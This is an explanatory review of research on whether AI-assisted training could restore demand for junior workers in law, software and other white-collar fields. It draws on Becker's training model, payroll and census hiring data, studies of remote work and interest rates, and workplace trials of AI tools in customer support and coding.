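# Can AI-Assisted Training Make Up for Falling Demand for Junior Workers?

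## What junior workers are hired for, and what it would mean to offset lost demand

A junior, or entry-level, worker is someone in the first years of an occupation who is still learning it. A senior worker has enough experience to work unsupervised and to judge what others produce. Law firms, consultancies, banks and software companies have long hired many juniors, partly for the work they do straight away and partly because some of them will later replace the seniors. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) notes that since late 2022 entry-level hiring has fallen sharply in the white-collar occupations most exposed to generative AI (software that produces text or code on request), while employment of older workers in those occupations has held steady or grown. In payroll records, the shortfall among young workers is about 19%. Over the same period,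 several workplace studies have found that AI tools help beginners more than experts, which suggests that using AI to make juniors productive sooner could make them worth hiring again. Whether that could work depends on what firms were paying juniors for.

### The bargain

First-year associates are salaried lawyers at the bottom of a large law firm. If a client is buying a company that holds several hundred leases, for example, an associate reads each one for clauses that could cause trouble after the sale, and the firm bills the client for her hours. The economist Luis Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, puts the rate at $400 to $600 an hour, without giving a source, and says juniors bill 2,000 hours a year. Each associate would then bring in $800,000 to $1.2 million if clients paid for every hour, but they don't. Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship*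 (2026), a column on Canadian law firms, describes vague instructions, overworked memos and a fair amount of junior time that firms quietly write off.

Economists call junior workers' pay low relative to what they bring in, though it can be high in absolute terms. The London office of the US firm Ropes & Gray pays newly qualified lawyers £165,000 a year before bonus, according to City AM's *Ropes & Gray offers junior lawyers 20 per cent billable credit*.

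The rest of her reward is what she learns. Roberts and Wilkins (2026) write in *The training crisis* that after some weeks and a few thousand documents, she knows what a normal clause looks like, how parties negotiate and where the risks are. She also learns from correction. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the associate drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up heavily, and the associate revises it. Much of what the senior lawyer passes on is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly pick up by doing the work or watching someone else do it.

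Nobody really knows how well the drudgery teaches. Roberts and Wilkins, who are alarmed at its disappearance, concede that no one has shown that exhausted associates reading documents at three in the morning are learning efficiently. There is firmer evidence that juniors learn from being near seniors, though it comes from software. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) followed engineers at a large online retailer. Before the pandemic, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 23.9% more comments on their code than engineers whose teams were split between two buildings ten minutes apart. Most of that advantage disappeared when the offices closed and everybody worked remotely. When the firm later called staff back three days a week, engineers on the teams that sat together became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs, relative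 to engineers on scattered teams, and the young and recently hired gained about twice as much as the average engineer. Experienced engineers, however, wrote less code when they sat near their colleagues.

### Becker's training problem

If teaching costs a senior's time, someone has to bear that cost, and the economist Gary Becker asked who. In *Investment in Human Capital* (1994), a chapter he first published in another form in 1962, Becker separates skills that are useful only at one firm from general skills, which a worker can take to any employer in the field. Reading contracts is a general skill. Once the associate has it, rival firms will pay her what she is now worth, so her own firm must match them, and it earns nothing extra for having taught her. In a competitive labour market, then, a firm will provide general training only if the trainee pays for it. She does so through her wage:

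W₀ = MP₀′ − C

W₀ is the junior worker's wage during training. MP₀′ is the value of what she could produce if she spent all her time working. C is the whole cost of training her, including the seniors' teaching time and the output lost while she learns. In a hypothetical example, if she could produce $100,000 of work in the year and training costs $40,000, the firm pays her $60,000. Later she produces and earns $180,000 a year, at that firm or another.

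A junior worker usually can't pay tuition for her training or borrow against her future salary. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, explains that an outsider cannot verify that tacit knowledge has been passed on, and a lender cannot repossess it if she defaults. A young worker without savings has only her labour to offer, so she does routine work in exchange for teaching and also learns from the work itself. Ide interprets the 100-hour weeks of junior investment bankers as what they give in return for working beside the best practitioners.

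Becker's argument is too strong, because some firms do pay for general training. German firms, for example, bear much of the cost of apprenticeships that teach widely useful skills. In *Why Do Firms Train?*, Acemoglu and Pischke (1996) argue that a firm learns how able its apprentices are while training them, but other employers can't observe this and suspect that anyone on the market was let go. Because these employers offer lower wages, the training firm can keep its apprentices while paying them less than they produce, which gives it a reason to make them more productive.

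To test this, Acemoglu and Pischke looked at apprentices who left for military service, which carries no such stigma. These apprentices seem to have been somewhat less able than those who stayed, yet their later wages were close to or above the stayers' wages, as one would expect if firms were underpaying the stayers. The mechanism is weaker where people change jobs often, because leaving then reveals little about ability. According to figures Acemoglu and Pischke cite, the median American with ten years' experience had held six jobs, compared with one or two for the median German.

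Poaching is a bigger problem for some firms than for others, and American professional firms are among the more exposed. At the retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied, engineers who had trained on teams that sat together were more likely to leave for better jobs while the offices were closed. Roberts and Wilkins point out that companies' in-house legal departments have for years hired lawyers trained elsewhere.

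### What changes when AI reads the contracts

Paul Saunders, chief strategy officer at the Canadian firm Stewart McKelvey, learned contract law by going through leases line by line. Slaw reports that he has seen how a junior with an AI tool can now summarize in minutes what once took days to read. In Becker's equation, this lowers MP₀′, the junior's potential output, because a client will not pay $500 an hour for reading that software does almost for free. The cost of training, C, need not fall with it, and may rise, because an hour of a senior's time is worth more if she can do more with AI in that hour. In the invented example, if the associate's potential output drops from $100,000 to $50,000 and training still costs $40,000, the break-even wage is $10,000. If potential output drops to $30,000, the break-even wage is −$10,000, which means the associate would have to pay the firm.

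Firms may now hold back from training junior workers because trainees produce too little while learning to cover the cost of teaching them. Garicano calls this the AI-Becker problem. Firms used to hold back because a rival might hire the workers once they were trained.

A second problem would remain even if each firm and each junior could agree on a wage. Afrouzi and colleagues point out that a firm deciding whether to automate contract review has no reason to count the skills its juniors would have taken to other firms in the industry, and no single junior can offer a pay cut big enough to change the decision. As a result, the industry ends up short of experienced people even though each firm's choice is sensible.

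AI can also work in the other direction, by raising what a well-trained junior produces and making her training more worthwhile. Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, describes the outcome as a race between the two effects in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), and he and Garicano model it formally in *Training in the Age of AI*. In their reasoning, a firm recovers its training costs over the months in which a junior produces more than she earns. If she learns faster, she can leave sooner, which gives the firm less time to recover those costs, so faster training helps the junior but may or may not help the firm that pays for it.

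### Three things "AI-assisted training" can mean

People use the phrase for activities that have little in common beyond the software.

When a junior does real work with an AI tool, any learning is a by-product. The law firm Goodwin plans to have new associates check the quality of the software's document review instead of doing the first round by hand, according to *Training Lawyers for the Age of AI*, a paper from Hotshot, a company that sells legal training. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a similar path for call centres, where a worker moves from answering calls to handling the cases the AI passes on, then to evaluating its answers, and later to supervising the operation. The worker still builds judgment at each step but practises on the AI's output. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay to redesign careers this way or will just hire fewer people.

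In AI-assisted training, software teaches junior workers or gives them a place to practice. Roberts and Wilkins imagine simulations that take a junior lawyer through hundreds of negotiations in a fraction of the time real ones would take, and systems that compare her drafts with an expert's. They doubt that these could fully replace real work, since people attend differently when a client's money is at stake. Pilots train extensively in simulators and still fly as co-pilots before taking command.

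*Amy Ross and Megan Baca Discuss How AI Is Changing Law Firm* (2025) describes how Ropes & Gray lets first-year associates spend about 20% of their annual hours target, roughly 400 hours, learning and experimenting with AI tools. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports that these hours count toward the target and that the firm does not charge clients for them. At Garicano's rates, that is $160,000 to $240,000 of billing per associate, if there was billable work to fill the time. Skill with AI tools is very general, so the firm is paying for training that Becker's trainee would have to pay for herself. The firm does get some work in return, because 25 teams of junior lawyers and summer recruits built tools meant for use across the firm in an internal competition.

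Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Roberts and Wilkins think a motivated lawyer can become good with AI in weeks or months, while legal judgment takes years of practice. An associate who has spent 400 hours on AI tools may produce a contract summary much faster but be no better at noticing errors in it.

### Two meanings of "offset"

Training could offset the fall in demand in the sense that firms once again want as many juniors as before, or in the sense that as many juniors as before eventually become seniors. Suppose, for illustration, that a law firm used to hire 100 first-years, of whom 20 were running cases on their own a decade later.

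The firm might keep hiring 100 juniors but end up with only 10 skilled lawyers. The juniors are busy, but because AI reads the leases and writes the first drafts, they never make the few hundred private mistakes from which older lawyers learned. According to Slaw's column, the profession is heading this way, with firms keeping their juniors but giving them fewer of the tasks that taught earlier recruits, unless the firms deliberately intervene. One employer described in the column has already moved his juniors from research memos to client calls and presentations, which keeps them employed and teaches them something, but not how to read a contract. Similarly, in Ide's model, automation can slow the spread of expertise even when entry-level jobs don't fall, because juniors end up working for less capable seniors.

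Or the firm might hire 50 graduates and still end up with 20 experienced lawyers, by training each graduate more carefully. Large law firms have room to do this because they have recruited many graduates, promoted a few and replaced the rest. The supply of experienced lawyers would not fall, but the other 50 graduates each year would need to find another way into the profession.

Hiring figures measure only the demand for juniors, and even then they need careful interpretation. US firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 new graduates in 2025, 7.5% fewer than the year before, according to industry data in LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026). Slaw's column cites a ten-year high in American legal employment. Both can be true because total employment also includes experienced lawyers and smaller firms. Payroll records can't yet show how many of the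 2025 recruits will be able to run a case alone in 2035.

### How researchers measure these things

Whether a junior produces more with AI is the easier question to study. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the tool at random, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the tool. In a staggered rollout, a firm gives the tool to some teams first, and researchers compare them with the teams that get it later. This works if the early teams were not already improving faster. Emanuel and colleagues used a similar comparison, with office closures in place of a new tool. Studies often report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. If results follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

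Researchers need other tools to study whether firms then hire more juniors. An exposure score rates an occupation by the number of its tasks that current AI could do, or that people already use AI to do. A high score does not mean that anyone has lost a job. Researchers use the scores to compare hiring in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations.

Whether lower prices make up for lost junior work depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If AI cuts the junior hours in each contract review by 10% and the price also falls by 10%, clients must buy about 11% more reviews to keep the same number of juniors busy. *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) predicts that cheaper and better services will create more work for firms, including for their most junior lawyers. But clients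 may also move work out of law firms. LawFuel reports that the telephone company AT&T has moved thousands of hours of law-firm work to its own AI unit and plans to cut the number of firms on its national list from about 30 to between 18 and 20.

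## Payroll and hiring records: how far entry-level demand has fallen

The 19% shortfall comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) follows a fixed set of those clients month by month, and an August 2026 update covers January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, enough to examine 22-to-25-year-olds separately by type of job.

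The three Stanford economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Their main scores depend on how many of a job's tasks a person could finish in half the time or less with a language model's help. Software development and customer service score high, while cleaning and manual labour score low.

Suppose there were 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2026 there were 89. Employment of the same age group in the three less exposed groups grew by about 10% over that time, so the 100 would have become 110 if they had kept pace. The relative shortfall compares 89 with 110:

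1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen by 11%, and the rest of the shortfall relative to the comparison group comes from growth in that group. This method can count one person twice. A graduate who would once have answered calls for a bank but now works in a warehouse lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group.

Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations rose by about 10%. Among 22-to-25-year-olds in all occupations, employment fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss in more exposed ones.

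The gap is still widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% by the same measure. Earlier versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but these are not comparable because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms.

### Fewer hires

Firms have mostly kept the junior workers they had and hired fewer new ones. In the ADP records, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If better training restores demand, the effect should show up in hiring.

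The decline also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes an index that sorts conversations with its AI model, Claude, by occupation and by whether the user hands over a task (automation) or works through it with the model (complementary use). Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both types of use and on overall use of Claude. Employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower where automation was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 4 points for workers in their late twenties and smaller still for older workers.

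AI-assisted training is a complementary use of AI, so the result for complementary use matters more here. Such use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. Occupations where people use AI as a helper have not shed juniors in the same way, but they have not added noticeably more of them either. The comparison is rough because it covers only one company's model, Claude, and people in the occupations with the least complementary use hardly use it at all.

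The age difference may exist because AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they pick up on the job. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which is written down and taught formally. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations where tacit knowledge, which comes from experience, matters. Only the pattern for experienced workers remains after adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs.

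### Education, earlier trends and national surveys

The biggest problem with the payroll study, as the researchers acknowledge, is that it is hard to separate the effect of AI exposure from that of education. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% college graduates, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs largely means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. In the main analysis, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. Controlling for education halves that estimate to 9 points. In a sample that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same control reduces the estimate from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

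The larger estimate, which doesn't control for education, is closer to the truth if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, because controlling for education would then remove part of AI's effect. The smaller estimate is better if something other than AI hurt graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. But problems specific to graduates can't explain the whole decline, because employment of young workers also weakened in exposed occupations that employ few graduates.

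Exposed occupations were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs during the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. A return to normal after the boom would explain only the first 13 points of that fall. The remaining 17 or so took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019.

The third caveat is that ADP's clients may not represent the country well. They are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 points in the ADP sample but by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey.

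The two sources differ mainly on education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services they nearly match, at 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey. These industries include the law firms, consultancies, banks and software companies where juniors traditionally advance to senior roles, so the discrepancy matters less for them than for the whole economy.

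### Government records

Administrative records, which employers must file, avoid some of the problems of surveys and of relying on one payroll company. Tucker (2026) of the US Census Bureau used them in *You're (not) Hired* to track employment among workers aged 22 to 24 by industry and state. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, employment in this age group fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The main cause was again a drop in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but Tucker attributes this to the smaller workforce, because the rate is new hires divided by the number of workers employed.

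*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026, revised in November) provides more recent figures. It uses the same administrative records for 21 states up to the end of 2025, and the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, up to September 2026. The table converts the paper's results into percentages and sets them beside the ADP figures. Definitions of exposed jobs differ somewhat between the three sources.

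| Records | Young workers in exposed jobs | Young workers in other jobs | Relative shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll, ages 22–25, to June 2026 | −11% | +10% | 19% |
| Administrative records, ages 22–24, to end of 2025 | −13% | +9% | 20% |
| Household survey, ages 22–25, July 2025 to September 2026 | 0% | +8% | 7% |

The administrative records closely support the payroll study, but the household survey supports it much less. In the survey, young people's employment in exposed occupations grew more slowly but did not fall in absolute terms. When Meng and Chen also subtract the change among workers aged 30 to 49, the survey's shortfall becomes 12%, because older workers in exposed jobs gained ground. Nearly all of that shortfall appeared after mid-2025. It shrinks to about 2%, and is no longer statistically significant, if small and large groups of workers count equally.

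### Remote work

Working from home could produce a similar pattern. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that juniors are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home, which makes them a worse investment for firms. This fits what Emanuel and colleagues found among software engineers when their offices closed.

The University of Warwick press release *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* (2026) describes a study of 650 million hiring records. According to the paper, these consist of 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to juniors fell to between 8 and 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

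The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because both affect many of the same occupations. Software developers, accountants and management consultants rank near the top for both, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Across 683 occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Lambert and Schindler estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote work on the junior share of hires, first separately and then together. Considered alone, an AI exposure score one standard deviation higher was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the junior share. This dropped to 0.41 points after they accounted for remote work. The effect of remote work fell only slightly, from 1.69 points to 1.42, after they accounted for AI exposure. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted away from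 juniors by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than similar firms that had not.

Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. Accounting for remote work reduced the estimated decline among the most exposed young workers only from 18 percentage points to 15. They also found a decline in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the results differ because ADP records workers' ages, whereas the résumé data classify workers as junior based on job titles and work history.

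Neither paper settles the matter. Lambert and Schindler could observe which firms offered remote work but had no comparable measure of which firms used AI, so their evidence on remote work is better than their evidence on AI. In their simulations, random errors in the AI score rarely led to misleading results, but this doesn't rule out problems from a score that systematically misjudges which jobs AI affects.

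Remote work and AI may be linked causes of the fall in entry-level demand. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine pieces that a machine could read. Research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues offers some evidence for a link, finding that firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

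If remote work caused the fall in demand for junior workers, AI-assisted training looks more promising. In Lambert and Schindler's model, firms hire a larger share of juniors when juniors learn faster or need less supervision. A tool that answered a new analyst's questions while her manager worked from home might help with both.

### Interest rates and the hiring slowdown

Hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall after the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out that November, according to two papers cited in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). One of the papers is *Looking for the Ladder*, by Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet.

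Job advertisements point to an even earlier start. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that advertisements for AI-exposed occupations began to fall behind others before 2022 and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior positions moved roughly in parallel. This is hard to reconcile with the payroll records, though advertisements measure hiring less directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

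A general hiring slowdown could hurt young workers most even if firms treated every age group alike. Workers stay in the 22-to-25 age group for only four years, so the group depends on new hires to replace those who age out. If hiring stops, the number of 24-year-old analysts falls quickly, while the number of 45-year-old analysts hardly changes. Jobs exposed to AI are especially vulnerable to this effect because many require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later. However, the Stanford team found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

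Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the interest-rate explanation in two ways. First, their estimate is almost unchanged, at 18 points, when they control for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, partly because the most responsive occupations, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Second, the gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall. The first response is weaker than it looks, because their measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of expensive borrowing on a software company.

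Tucker's estimate is more useful because it puts an upper limit on the effect of interest-rate policy, which might account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment by mid-2025. But Tucker finds no evidence that it explains the sudden drop in hiring in the most exposed industries.

Past recessions give another reason for caution. Meng and Chen applied today's exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath. Young workers' employment in exposed industries fell relative to older workers' by about 15% in and after 2001 and 18% in and after 2008–09, compared with 16% recently. Generative AI played no part in the first two declines, so this pattern alone can't identify it as the cause of the recent one. But in both recessions, employment in exposed industries also fell for older workers. This time it appears to have risen slightly for them,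 and young workers have fallen behind by much more than they did in calmer periods between 2004 and 2019.

### Firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't addresses the question more directly than comparing occupations by their AI exposure scores, provided researchers can tell which firms use AI. To identify these firms, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for job advertisements seeking someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,000 American firms in their data had posted one. These firms were mostly large and accounted for about 16% of the jobs in the sample.

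Junior employment followed the same path in both groups of firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, by about 9% relative to the others after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Slower hiring again explains most of the decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger also aligned firms by the date of their first such advertisement and found no significant difference in the two years before it. A decline began about two quarters after the advertisement and reached 8% after two years.

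Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' advertisements for juniors, but tasks that seniors usually do did not replace them. Firms might have a reason to hire more juniors if AI let them take on more advanced work, but there is little sign of a shift to such work in these data, which end in 2025.

The timing is odd, however, because the decline began in early 2023, when AI models were far less capable than they are now and few firms had reorganized around them. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, though they can't test this with their data. If firms expected too much too soon, some of the lost hiring could return. Remote work could also explain the decline if the firms that adopted AI were also those with the most remote work. The researchers' method removes anything that affects a firm's juniors and seniors equally,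 but remote work probably affects juniors more.

Other studies of firms that adopted AI report better results for workers. SIEPR describes research by the expense-management company Ramp, which found that firms' total employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, with the heaviest spenders driving the growth. This need not contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger, because a firm can grow while hiring fewer juniors. Meng and Chen cite a stronger challenge, a study that links adoption of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. The effect may depend on the type of tool, as it does in the ADP records.

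### Europe

The best-known European evidence comes from Denmark and shows almost no effect. The economists Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, across 7,000 workplaces, and matched their answers to government records. According to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, they found that adopting AI had no effect on earnings or hours worked. Data on people who already have jobs wouldn't show whether employers were hiring fewer graduates, but Meng and Chen report that a 2026 paper by the same economists also finds no fall in early-career employment specific to AI adopters.

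Elsewhere in Europe, the results are closer to those in America. In the United Kingdom, according to Lambert and Schindler's review, highly exposed firms reduced employment, mostly in junior positions. Meng and Chen cite French research on permanent contracts that found fewer hires and fewer terminations among young workers in highly exposed jobs, as in the ADP records. They also cite Swedish researchers who warn against treating a decline in young workers' employment as proof that AI is replacing them. Swedish law gives employers reasons to let newer staff go first, so young workers can be the first to lose their jobs in any downturn. None of these studies covers Germany, whose apprenticeships would make it an especially useful comparison.

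### Why unemployment has hardly moved

Unemployment among recent American college graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026, although a fall in entry-level hiring might be expected to raise it. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared June, July and August, when a new class of graduates was looking for work, with earlier summers. They also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added almost two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate still did not rise significantly in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was linked to the availability of remote work.

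SIEPR puts the unemployment rate for recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier. But since 2022, unemployment has risen about as much in the occupations least exposed to AI as in the most exposed. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, finds a link between exposure and falling employment, but only for younger workers and with only a slight effect on overall unemployment.

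These results are compatible with a real fall in hiring, because young people who can't get one kind of job often take another. In the ADP records, gains in less exposed occupations have offset most of the loss. A law graduate who manages a shop counts as employed but isn't learning to practise law. Hiring within the occupation is therefore the better indicator of the future supply of senior professionals.

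### How much there is to offset

None of these records can establish how much of the decline AI has caused. The ADP data include age and occupation, but the firms are anonymous, so researchers can't match them with data on which ones use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger can identify some adopters but will miss firms whose staff use ChatGPT without telling anyone. Researchers would need data on hiring, AI use and remote work from the same firms, and even then the firms that chose AI might differ from the rest in other ways.

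The more recent part of the decline is harder to explain without AI. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom could plausibly explain a fall in 2022 and 2023, and SIEPR notes that, with further controls, the Stanford estimates show little decline before 2024. Those two causes are less convincing explanations for a gap that was still growing in June 2026. Remote work remains a serious alternative explanation for the whole period.

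The cause of the fall in entry-level hiring affects what training would have to achieve. Hiring could recover without any change in training if it fell because of interest rates. But if AI now does the work juniors used to do, a trained junior has to add enough value beyond what the software provides alone to cover her wage and the cost of teaching her.

Becker's equation implies that lower pay could make juniors worth hiring again, but there is little sign of this so far. At ADP's clients, starting salaries for young recruits show no obvious relationship with AI exposure, although the figures leave out bonuses and shares. Tucker finds only slightly slower earnings growth. A study that Lambert and Schindler cite reports that starting pay for junior positions fell 6.3% at exposed firms, but pay for mid-level positions fell by almost as much, so juniors became hardly any cheaper by comparison.

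Based on the ADP figures, young people's employment in exposed occupations would have to rise by about 12% from its June 2026 level to return to its November 2022 level, and by about 24% to catch up with less exposed jobs.

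## Workplace trials of AI tools: how much novices and experts gain

Juniors would have to become more valuable to employers to win back those jobs. The most detailed evidence that AI can make them so comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by online chat for a large American software company. They solved 15% more problems per hour on average when an AI tool suggested replies. Beginners gained far more, while the most experienced workers gained almost nothing.

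### The customer-support rollout

The company's customers were small American businesses asking about things like payroll, taxes and lost passwords. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and workers spent most of it finding out what was wrong. The tool ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, several generations behind what firms can buy now. It suggested replies during the chat and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the workers could see the suggestions, and they were free to ignore them.

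The rollout was staggered and took place mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Every worker needed a three-hour lesson first, and only two people were available to teach it, so members of the same team got the tool at different times. Managers decided who went first, which would exaggerate the benefit if they chose their best people. To check for this, the researchers replaced each worker's own start date with the date her team first got access, and the estimated gain was larger.

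Workers solved about two problems an hour before they had the tool, and about 0.3 more per hour with it. Their chats became almost four minutes shorter, and they handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and customers' satisfaction scores barely changed, so on average the extra speed didn't lower quality.

The researchers also ranked workers by speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction. The bottom fifth solved 36% more problems an hour with the tool, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Workers in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, and those with over a year's experience solved no more than before. Each comparison adjusts for the other, so experience and earlier performance each affected how much workers gained. The raw figures show no sign that the strongest workers got worse, as they should have if the weakest were just recovering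 from a bad spell and the strongest were coming off a good one.

Among the best workers, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the suggestions may have distracted these workers, or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

For a firm deciding whether to train anyone, the speed of learning matters more than the average gain. Newcomers without the tool started at about 1.8 problems an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months. Customers also became almost a quarter less likely to ask for a manager, which probably saved supervisors some time. In Becker's equation, the tool raises the trainee's output and probably lowers the cost of training her. Newer workers were also less likely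 to quit, which gives the firm longer to recover its training costs, although managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

### How the best workers' habits reach beginners

The tool's developers trained it on past chats, labelled by how quickly and successfully each one ended, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Good support workers do many things that no manual covers, such as asking more questions before proposing a fix, which takes longer at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. A model can learn such habits from examples without anyone writing them down. If this is how the tool works, it passes the best workers' habits on to beginners but offers the best workers little that is new to them.

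The text of the chats fits this explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between strong and weak workers' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 once they had the tool. That change is bigger than it sounds, since even one worker's messages from different months scored only about 0.67. The weaker workers' writing changed more. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because the messages also depend on what customers ask.

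Workers who followed more of the suggestions also gained more. On average, workers accepted 38% of them. The 20% of workers who accepted the fewest in their first month became about 10% more productive, compared with close to 25% for the 20% who accepted the most. The tool saved the largest share of time on moderately rare problems, which came up often enough for the model to learn them but not for a single worker to.

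The best workers came to accept suggestions as readily as everyone else, even though they gained little from them. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions of the tool will have fewer good examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found no decline in the tool's quality, but they studied it for only a short period.

### What happened when the tool failed

A beginner who works from an AI tool's good suggestions may have learned nothing herself. The researchers measured how workers performed without the tool during its occasional outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours.

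During outages, workers who had been using the tool still finished chats 15 to 25% faster than they had before they first got it. This gain was very small after one month of access but clear after three. It appeared only among workers who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start; those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, no matter how long they had had access.

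This offers some hope that juniors will learn by working with AI, but the evidence is thin. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The speed-up during outages was also larger than the 10 to 15% estimated with the same method when the tool was working, and learning alone would not normally make people faster without the tool than with it. Customers may have brought easier problems during those hours. The researchers could measure only how long each chat took, so they don't know whether workers solved as many problems without the tool.

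### Early trials in coding and writing

Software companies found a similar pattern with GitHub Copilot, which in the early form they tested suggested code as a developer typed. Walsh, in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, describes three trials analysed by Cui, Demirer and their co-authors. Microsoft gave the tool to randomly chosen developers and compared them with the rest for seven months, and Accenture did the same for four. An unnamed electronics manufacturer gave it to everyone over two months, with some teams starting up to six weeks before others. The trials covered 4,867 developers, as Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) note in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

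Across the three companies, developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. Recent hires and junior developers completed 27 to 39% more, and senior developers 8 to 13% more, partly because newer and junior developers adopted Copilot more readily. The researchers never saw the code, so they can't say whether the juniors' extra work was good or whether senior colleagues had to fix it.

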